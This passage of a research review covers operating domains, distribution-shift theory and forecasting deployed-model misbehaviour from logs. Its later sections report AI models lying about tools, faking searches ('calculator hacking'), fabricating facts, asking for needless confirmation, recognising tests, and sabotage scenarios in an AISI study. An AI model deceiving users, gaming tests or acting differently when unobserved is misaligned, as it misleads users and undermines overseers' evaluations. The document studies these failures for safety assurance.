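A simpler method draws the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. That region can include combinations that never occur, such as flying low and fast when the records contain only low, slow flight and high, fast flight. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's domain. The simpler method still accepted 54.7% of the points there, while the researchers' method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% after they gave it examples from the region to exclude.

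An operating domain derived from data shows where the data are dense, which may differ from where the system is safe. If drivers often speed in fog, a domain derived from their records will include speeding in fog. It will also leave out safe conditions that nobody recorded.

### Weighting the conditions

A boundary doesn't specify how often each condition inside it occurs, and testers need those frequencies to estimate overall accuracy. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so a representative sample would give 90.7%. Both testers scored their results correctly, and either could get 90.7% by reweighting them to match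 that ratio.

Wiesbrock's method starts with a structured list of the things and conditions in the domain, then assigns probabilities to their combinations. For automatic trains, the list includes tracks, signals, weather and people. There are too many combinations to set each probability by hand, so the modeler specifies how common each condition is by itself and adds rules about how conditions depend on each other. An algorithm then gives the combinations probabilities that fit both the frequencies and the rules.

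Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 60% of the time. If the two were independent, warm snow would occur 3% of the time. A rule against warm snow moves all the snow into the cold 40%, where it falls 12.5% of the time, and keeps the overall rates of snow and warmth the same. Looser rules can express tendencies, for example that midday is usually warmer than night.

Ideally, the modeler keeps dividing the conditions until the system is likely to have the same failure rate throughout each class. This requirement is weaker than homogeneity because members of a class can still get different results. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly divide conditions this way systematically with realistic resources, but cites earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models did better than tests chosen to cover combinations.

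The model also helps to decide how many tests to run. If the highest acceptable failure rate is *p₀* and we expect the true rate to be a lower figure *p*, the number of randomly drawn tests should be at least

$$n_{\min}=\left(\frac{a\,s(p)+b\,s(p_0)}{p_0-p}\right)^{2},\qquad s(q)=\sqrt{q-q^2}.$$

Here *s(q)* is the standard deviation of one pass-or-fail result when the failure rate is *q*. *a* and *b* are positions on the normal curve, set by the permitted chances of rejecting an acceptable system and of accepting an unacceptable one. A permitted chance of 5% gives about 1.64. For *p₀* = 0.1%, *p* = 0.05% and a 5% chance of each mistake, we need about 31,500 tests. That is over ten times the 2,995 tests needed for the same limit when there are no failures, because a system that fails once in 2,000 cases will probably fail several times during such a long test.

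### Scenarios nobody listed

All these methods depend on which conditions the developers list or record. For example, an operating domain for landing might specify ranges for light and weather but leave out insects on the lens. A swarm could then cover the lens without violating any of the specified ranges.

ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a vehicle with a working camera fails to distinguish a white truck from bright sky. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous.

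| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Area 1: confirm by testing | Area 4: no harm, but no evidence either |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: redesign the system or restrict its use | Area 3: search for these scenarios |

Developers reduce area 2 by improving the system or excluding the scenario from the system's operating domain. Exclusion helps only if the car, or someone in it, can tell when the scenario occurs. Developers reduce area 3 by searching for new hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests. Each hazard they find moves to area 2, where they can deal with it.

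A team can never show that area 3 is empty, but it can estimate how often unfamiliar scenarios still turn up. Suppose the team samples 10,000 independent scenes from ordinary driving, and 20 kinds of scene appear exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next scene is of a new kind is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. This estimate applies only to driving like that in the sample, depends on how finely the team divides scenes into kinds, and doesn't show how many of the new kinds are hazardous.

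### What could the domain of a chatbot be?

A general-purpose model has no physical setting, such as a runway or road, that limits its inputs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the resulting range of possible uses makes its risks intractable to evaluate. Aviation authorities certify specific aircraft designs against specific requirements, and no one certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

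To support these assessments, Khlaaf offers a taxonomy with five main categories: the application (17 examples, including law and health), the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the organization's assets. Assessors work through the categories and consider what could go wrong in each. A legal research tool and a medical one could use the same model but have different users and consequences.

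Such a taxonomy helps people find risks, but they often can't use it to tell whether a given prompt is inside the domain. "Can my employer make me take this medicine?" could belong to law, health or both.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, sets a much stricter requirement, though for programs that check a model's reasoning rather than for the model itself. The domain must be a rule, stated in advance, that we can check on the form of the input before running the program. Yin gives these examples:

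- A program that finds every solution of an equation accepts polynomial equations of degree four or less with real coefficients.
- A program that applies the Alvarado score, a clinical rule for suspected appendicitis, accepts records with all eight required fields filled in.
- A program that checks types in computer code accepts any term that fits the grammar of its type language.

Defining the domain as whatever equations the solver solves would make the claim circular. Yin proposes testing whether a domain was drawn honestly by trying cases just outside it, where the claim that the solver finds every solution must fail. That seems too strict. A solver may also find every solution of *x*⁵ = 32, which has degree five, and a cautious boundary wasn't drawn dishonestly just because the program sometimes works beyond it. Failures just inside the boundary would be a much better reason to reject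 the claim.

For open-ended questions, a checkable rule can easily group inputs that call for different behavior. "English prompts of under 500 words" is a clear domain, but it includes requests for instructions on making nerve gas along with harmless ones. Yin accepts that tasks such as fact-checking have no formal domain in which a checker could guarantee completeness.

A developer could combine the two approaches by assessing one intended use, such as questions about employment law, and placing a fixed classifier in front of the assistant to admit only those questions. The prompts it admits then form a checkable domain, even if the phrase "questions about employment law" is vague. The developer must test separately how the assistant behaves on admitted prompts and how well the classifier matches the intended use. As with the landing camera, a description people understand must be connected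 to the inputs the model receives, and here the classifier makes that connection.

### People who ignore the boundary

Describing an operating domain in a manual doesn't by itself keep users within it. In May 2016, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver assistance hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car let drivers use Autopilot on roads Tesla hadn't designed it for. The board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

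Chatbot users have even less reason to respect a boundary, because a forbidden question takes no more effort to type than a permitted one. If a company's terms of use exclude medical advice but its assistant still answers medical questions, those questions are part of the assistant's actual use. The company has to block them reliably or include them in its tests.

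## Which claims survive which kinds of distribution shift?

A system can stay inside its operating domain and still fail more often in use than it did in tests. For example, a landing camera might fail on 1% of clear approaches and 20% of hazy ones. If the testers flew mostly in clear weather and the airline flies to a hazy airport, the camera's overall failure rate will rise even though the rates for clear and hazy approaches stay the same. The change in weather is a *distribution shift*, a difference between testing and use in how often each input occurs or in which outputs are correct.

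Write *x* for an input, *y* for the correct output, and *p(x, y)* for how often each pair occurs in testing. We can split this distribution in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

*p(y | x)* is the probability that *y* is the correct output for input *x*, and *p(x | y)* is the probability of input *x* among cases whose correct output is *y*. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) describes the main kinds of shift by which of these probabilities changes. The last column below follows from the probability that stays fixed, assuming the system itself doesn't change.

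| Shift | What changes | What we assume stays fixed | What carries over from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | *p(x)*, how often each input occurs | *p(y \| x)* | The failure rate on each particular input |
| Label | *p(y)*, how often each output is correct | *p(x \| y)* | The failure rate among cases with the same correct output |
| Concept | *p(y \| x)*, which output is correct for an input | *p(x)* | How often the system gives each output, but not how often it is right |
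| Subpopulation | The share of cases from each group | *p(x, y)* within each group | The failure rate in each group |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. This is a covariate shift, because the images change but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) uses revised treatment protocols as an example of concept shift. Doctors now treat the same patients differently, so the same features can lead to a different outcome.

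Covariate and label shift can look identical to someone who sees only the inputs. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and 80% of those with flu and 20% of the others have a fever. Then 26% of patients have a fever. A month later, 50% do. If a neighboring clinic has started to send over its fever patients, this may be a covariate shift. In that case, the chance of flu is still 31% for a patient with a fever and 3% for one without, so about 17% of patients now have flu. If the flu season has begun, it is a label shift. The fever rate is still 80% among patients with flu and 20% among the others, so the share of patients with flu must have risen to 50%.

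The strength of a claim also affects whether it survives. A proof that a system is right on every input in a class survives any change in how common each input is, as long as the inputs stay in the class and the correct outputs stay the same. A jailbreak that works on a given model also keeps working, however rare it becomes. Failure rates and averages depend on how common each input is, so they can change when the frequencies do.

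### Reweighting old results

When only the mix of cases changes, we can reweight the old results, as with the cats and dogs, instead of running more tests. If 90% of the landing camera's test approaches were clear and 10% were hazy, its overall failure rate was

$$0.9\times 1\% + 0.1\times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

At an airport where half the approaches are hazy, it will be

$$0.5\times 1\% + 0.5\times 20\% = 10.5\%.$$

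The general method is to multiply each test result by *q(x)/p(x)*, where *p* is the distribution in testing and *q* is the distribution in use. This ratio is how many times more common an input is in use than in testing. Here, each hazy test result is multiplied by 5 and each clear one by 5/9.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a few results carry most of the weight. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 tests reweighted this way provide about as much information as 360 tests at the new airport. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes this loss of precision and that reweighting is impossible when the old data don't cover the new inputs. Suppose a tenth of the approaches at the new airport are in snow, which the testers never tried, and the rest are split equally between clear weather and haze. Clear and hazy approaches contribute 9.45 percentage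 points of failures. Snow could add anything from zero to ten points, and reweighting can't narrow that range because there are no snow results to reweight.

Reweighting also gives the wrong answer if the failure rate within a group changes. If the haze at the new airport is thicker and the camera fails on 40% of hazy approaches there, its overall failure rate is 20.5%, but reweighting still gives 10.5%. Dividing the haze into light and thick would fix this if the testers flew in both.

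Even if we don't know the new mix, we can bound the failure rate after a covariate shift. If no input becomes more than *M* times as common, the failure rate can rise at most *M*-fold. Haze became five times as common in the example, so this bound would be 14.5%. The worst-case limit for a hidden subgroup is a special case of this bound, since restricting a class to a twentieth of its inputs makes each of those inputs 20 times as common.

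### The Ben-David bound

Developers often have labeled data from an old setting, meaning inputs with their correct outputs, but only unlabeled inputs from a new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how many mistakes a classifier could make in the new setting. Suppose a developer chooses a classifier *h*, which answers 0 or 1, from a family *H*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the unlabeled samples, every *h* in the family satisfies

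$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda.$$

- **ε_T(h)** and **ε_S(h)** are the classifier's error rates in the new setting (the target) and the old one (the source).
- **½ d̂** measures how different the two sets of inputs look to this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. This term is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair.
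- **The square root** allows for estimating that gap from samples. There are *m′* unlabeled inputs from each setting, and *d* is the family's VC dimension.
- **λ** is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

A developer can estimate every term on the right except λ without knowing any correct outputs in the new setting. Estimating λ requires labels from the new setting, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of those wouldn't need to rely on the old data. They tried the theory on Amazon reviews, training a classifier on reviews of one type of product and using it to recognize positive reviews of another. They assumed λ was small there, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for a book as for a frying pan.

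The bound is more useful for its structure than for its numbers. The classifiers in that experiment had a VC dimension of 1,601, and there were at most 6,000 unlabeled reviews per product type, so the square-root term alone is about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take roughly 400 million reviews of each type. However, a rough estimate of the distance did track the error. The researchers trained a second classifier to tell which product type a review came from, and the more easily it could do so, the more mistakes the original classifier made on the new type.

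λ can be large even when the old and new inputs look alike and each input keeps its correct output. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are points in a long numbered row. The old inputs are the odd numbers, whose correct answer is always 0, and the new inputs are the even numbers, whose correct answer is always 1. Each stretch of the row contains nearly equal shares of old and new inputs, so classifiers that divide the row at a threshold can hardly separate the two. No number has two different correct answers, so this counts as a covariate shift. Yet a classifier that always answers 0 is right on every old input and wrong on every new one. The example resembles Goodman's emeralds, with "odd" in place of "examined before 2030".

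They also show that reweighting can help or harm in two cases that a developer can't tell apart. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. All the new inputs are above 0.9. The developer wants a classifier that answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. On the old data, the best threshold is 0.7, which gives wrong answers only above 0.9. Giving more weight to old inputs that resemble the new ones moves the threshold to 1.

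| Correct answer for the new inputs | Errors with threshold 0.7 | Errors with threshold 1, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Still 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Changed to 0 | 0% | 100% |

The labeled old data and the unlabeled new data are the same in both rows. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved more generally that, without new labels, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed given only a covariate shift and similar inputs, or only a covariate shift and a small λ. Similar inputs and a small λ together are enough.

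Some developers instead train a model to represent old and new inputs in the same way, which shrinks the distance term. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes et al., 2019) gives a constructed example of a model that does this and makes few errors on the old data but still fails on the new data.

### What happens under real shifts

Because theory leaves so much open, researchers have collected examples of real shifts. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets, including tissue slides from different hospitals, animal photographs from different camera traps, and satellite images from different years and regions. Some of the tests involve a subpopulation shift, and others involve *domain generalization*, where the test cases come from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital, so there is no old failure rate to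 reweight.

One model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. On all ten datasets, ordinarily trained models did substantially worse after the shift, and existing methods for handling shifts didn't close the gap.

Similar problems occur with tables of numbers and categories. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) built 15 prediction tasks from hospital records, surveys, loan applications and similar sources in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. The table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned standard model lost on five of them.

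| Prediction | What changes | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student answers the next question correctly | School | 34.5 points |
| Whether a borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 points |
| Whether a hospital readmits a diabetic patient within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 points |
| Whether someone voted in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 points |
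| Whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 points |

These benchmarks can't show how often shifts reduce accuracy, because the researchers picked datasets on which accuracy fell. Koh's team lists shifts it left out because they caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location in a task of recognizing objects on the road.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained thousands of image models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on held-out old data. After they converted both accuracies to positions on the normal curve, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNet and a second test set that other researchers had built by the same procedure, and 98.4% for the satellite images. Old and simple methods fell on the same line as modern networks.

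If a developer has measured several models in both settings, this line can predict how another model will do in the new one. It can't predict the loss for the first model, since drawing the line requires labeled data from the new setting. The line also differs from one shift to the next.

Some shifts produce no such line. Miller's team tested tumor-detection models on tissue slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from 95% down to about 50% on the new one, no better than guessing. The hospitals stained and imaged their slides differently. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can reverse when training data contain wrong labels and irrelevant features, so that models with higher accuracy on the old data do worse on the new.

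On the TableShift tasks, accuracy on the old data and the change in how common each label was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. That suggests label shift matters a lot, but methods designed to handle it didn't reduce the drop in accuracy. Gardner and colleagues add that nearly all real shifts are an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift.

### When several things change at once

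Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, analyzes one kind of mixture. A shift is *factorizable* if we can write the ratio of new to old frequencies as a weight for the input times a weight for the correct output:

$$\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}=h(x)\,g(y).$$

Every such shift is a combination of a label shift and a covariate shift, in either order. At the clinic, this would happen if flu season began and the neighbor then sent over its fever patients.

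Allowing both changes makes the assumption more realistic but lets us infer almost nothing from the inputs. If half the patients now have a fever and we know only that the shift is factorizable, the share with flu could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Tasche stresses that without some assumption about the shift, nobody can meaningfully predict the new correct outputs from unlabeled data.

When labels from both settings are available, we can measure what changed. Concept shift is usually defined by comparing the correct outputs for the same input before and after the shift, which is impossible for new inputs that never occurred in the old setting. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, instead match the old inputs with the new ones, mostly pairing inputs that are close together. Covariate shift is then roughly the average distance between paired inputs,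 and concept shift is the average difference between their correct outputs. Chen and Xia prove that the error in the new setting is at most the old error plus these two shifts, each multiplied by a factor that depends on how sharply the model's output and the penalty for mistakes can change.

The example of the odd and even numbers is a pure covariate shift under the usual definition. Under Chen and Xia's definition, it has a tiny covariate shift, because each odd number has an even neighbor, and the largest possible concept shift. Their definition seems more useful to a tester, who wants to know whether results on old inputs apply to similar new ones. But it requires choosing a measure of distance between inputs, which is hard to do for text.

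Sorting real data without such a method can be fairly arbitrary. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies four of its eight business prediction tasks as mainly covariate shift and the other four as a mixture of covariate and concept shift. Accuracy rose most between validation and testing on the four mixed tasks, in one case by 63 points. Accuracy can rise because easy cases have become more common, so these increases are weak evidence that the correct outputs changed.

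### Do the categories fit language models?

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the standard categories to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The categories require each input to have a correct output, and for a chatbot, policy often determines what that output is. Suppose a developer used to allow detailed questions about pesticide chemistry and now forbids them. Users send the same prompts as before, but the correct response to some of them is now a refusal. This is a concept shift, like a revised treatment protocol.

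The claim "The assistant answers 95% of questions about pesticides" survives a change in policy if the model stays the same, because it describes only what the assistant does. The claim "The assistant follows the policy 95% of the time" doesn't survive, but a developer can update it by grading the recorded responses again under the new policy, without rerunning the model.

A change in the share of harmful requests could be a label shift, if the label is the correct output, "refuse" or "answer". The refusal rate on harmful requests and the over-refusal rate on harmless ones would then stay the same, and the developer would only have to combine them in new proportions. But this holds only if harmful requests look the same as before. Attackers who learn that one wording fails will try another, and then the old refusal rate no longer applies.

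It is also often unclear what the new inputs have shifted from. The tissue classifiers learned from slides from known hospitals, but a language model learns from a huge mix of text that outsiders usually can't inspect, and is then trained further on other data. A widely used 2023 taxonomy of generalization research, by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, therefore classifies shifts by where in this process they occur as well as by kind. A prompt may be unlike anything in the fine-tuning data and still be common in the original training text. For a claim about a finished model, the shift that matters is from test inputs to inputs in use, and a tester can at least know the test inputs.

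Michel describes two further ways to classify shifts in language. The first is by cause, such as changes in word meaning over time or the habits of the people who create the data. In one well-known case, workers asked to write a sentence contradicting another often just added a word like "not". Models learned to treat such words as a sign of contradiction and failed on sentences without that pattern. The second way separates *local* shifts from *global* ones. We can produce local shifts by altering individual texts, for example by adding typos. Global shifts include a move from news articles to social media.

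The same text may come from different writers after a shift. Michel mentions "queer", which people can use as an insult or to describe themselves. Suppose a comment containing it is offensive 5% of the time when the writer belongs to the group it describes and 90% of the time otherwise. If group members write 80% of such comments on one site and 20% on another, the comment is offensive 22% of the time on the first site and 73% on the second. This is only a covariate shift if the input includes whether the writer belongs to the group, since the rate for each kind of writer is fixed, but it is a concept shift for a model given only the text.

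Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study this problem. The missing information can be about the writer or the person who labeled the text, or it can be in the text itself but absent from the model's internal representation. Reweighting by what the model can represent then gives the wrong answer. The researchers bound the mistake by

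$$|\text{bias}|\;\le\;\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

A tester can calculate σ, which measures how poorly the visible information predicts the model's loss, and ν, which grows as the visible inputs in the two settings become less alike. The other three quantities describe the missing information. *C_Y* is how much it would help to predict the loss, *C_D* is how much it would help to distinguish the two settings, and ρ is how closely those two effects go together. The tester can't calculate these three from the data, so has to choose plausible values, for instance by checking how much some known variable matters. With labels from the new setting, the tester can also work backward from the observed loss to see how strong the missing information must have been.

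Testing a language model on one shifted dataset doesn't settle how it will handle others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of open models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. One model scored 96.1% on the kind of data it had trained on, 86.0% on one of the other datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. A model that did better than expected on one new dataset, given its score on familiar data, sometimes also did better than expected on another and sometimes did worse, depending on the model and the pair of datasets. The researchers tested only one task and no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may be more consistent. But the result counts against describing any model as simply "robust to distribution shift".

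Unlabeled prompts can show that the inputs have changed, but seldom which assumption still holds. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when there are far more possible inputs than anyone can sample, the same input will rarely appear in both the old and new samples. Any pattern of correct outputs then fits the covariate shift assumption, since no input appears twice with different answers. Prompts are this varied, so a tester who calls a change in prompts a covariate shift is usually assuming that the correct responses to a given prompt have stayed the same, which the prompts alone can't confirm.

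A random sample of new inputs with correct labels largely avoids the problem. If reweighting predicts a failure rate of 10.5%, checking 400 such inputs will show whether that is right to within about three percentage points, whichever kind of shift occurred. But nobody can draw that sample before release, so a developer needs some other reason to expect that the part assumed to be fixed won't change. A doctor has such a reason, because the biology of flu makes it likely to cause fevers about as often next winter as last. A developer has much less reason to expect that people seeking help with nerve gas will keep wording their requests the same way.

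## Can records of past use stand in for future use?

Before a release, the closest substitute for a sample of future inputs is a sample of what people sent to the previous system. Software engineers relied on this idea long before chatbots. They use an *operational profile* to describe how people use a program. Musa (1999) defines it as a complete list of the program's functions and the probability of each.

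Musa's example is a telephone service. For customers without a pager, voice calls that someone answers make up 18% of its operations and voice calls that nobody answers make up 17%. Faxes make up another 15%. A tester with 1,000 tests to run would therefore spend about 150 of them on faxes. Suppose faxes fail 2% of the time and everything else fails 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is then

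$$0.15\times 2\% + 0.85\times 0.1\% = 0.385\%,$$

and more than three quarters of the failures involve faxes.

The input class here is whatever users send, weighted by how often they send it. A developer with logs can draw a random sample of past conversations, which will contain each common kind of request in roughly the right proportion. This removes the need to list every function of a chatbot, which nobody could do.

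### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses logs of past use to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
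2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the instructions that an AI grader will use for each kind of misbehavior, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

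The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the four, they tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as hate, and most of the others covered forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tools. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release.

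Two simpler methods served as baselines for the simulation. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as for the previous model.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Over three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for 7 (54%). However, a developer can't tell before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 rates the researchers could compare, the simulation was right for 20 and Challenging Prompts for 16.

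The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate.

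Typical errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast of no change will correlate well with the outcome. On the published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. By the scoring rule the researchers chose in advance, the simulation was no better on average than assuming no change. It gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

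The search for new kinds of misbehavior has been tested on only one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found in retrospect that their search would have caught it before release. But calculator hacking was quite common in that model, so this is weak evidence that the search would catch rarer misbehavior.

### Separating changed traffic from a faulty simulation

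A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model send different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own users. Write *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's users in the simulation, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers its own users there, and *r*(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

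$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed traffic}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{simulated environment}}.$$

The two errors can cancel. If new traffic makes the forecast half what it should be and the simulation doubles it, the forecast will look perfect.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the simulation's software and the real product's, which they have since fixed.

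The old conversations were a fairly good substitute for the new ones, which is encouraging for the use of old logs. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold after a big jump in capability. Rates for a single model also varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between releases. Recent logs may therefore work better than a long history, although changes to the system prompt could explain some of the weekly variation.

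Tools make the environment much harder to imitate. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. So the researchers used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

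They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model, shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. Rates of misbehavior in the simulated sessions were also similar to those in real sessions with the same model.

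### Using public conversations

Outside auditors can't see a company's logs, so OpenAI also tested a public substitute. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had three models write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

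*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within about a factor of 11. They are precise enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but often too rough to show whether a problem is getting worse.

The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, which include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little that would bring out these failures. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to study ordinary chat, but a good result would provide little evidence about a coding agent.

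Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages elaborate scenarios to bring out dangerous behavior, the two rankings were nearly identical. Everyday chat may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

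### When a model can tell a test from real use

Another advantage of real conversations over handwritten tests is that they are harder for models to recognize as tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell test inputs from inputs in real use. It divides an input class such as "requests for X" into test requests and real requests, and before release a tester can usually sample only the test requests.

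Goodman's problem matters in practice here because every test result fits "the model behaves well" and "the model behaves well in tests" equally. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it, whereas an emerald's color doesn't change when someone examines it.

Conventional tests are very easy to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, often relying on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones.

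*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a harder mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best. Their judgments depended partly on which model had written a conversation, not only on whether it was a test. Every model judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use, even after another model rewrote the last few messages. A replayed conversation can therefore carry traces of the model that wrote its earlier replies.

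Many developers measure how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test, which is easier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares this rate in safety tests with the rate in real traffic. But a low rate can be misleading. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned the possibility in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often, 72% of the time, but mentioned the possibility in 11% of interactions. A developer who tracked only the mentions would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less able to recognize tests.

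### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to find out how models can tell they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, built simulated coding sessions in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. In the same simulation, they also ran ordinary tasks taken from AISI staff's use of a coding agent.

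The models could hardly tell the simulation from real use on the ordinary tasks. When shown one real and one simulated transcript, most models picked out the simulated one less than half the time, and the best model did so 62% of the time. They were much better at recognizing the sabotage scenarios, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive.

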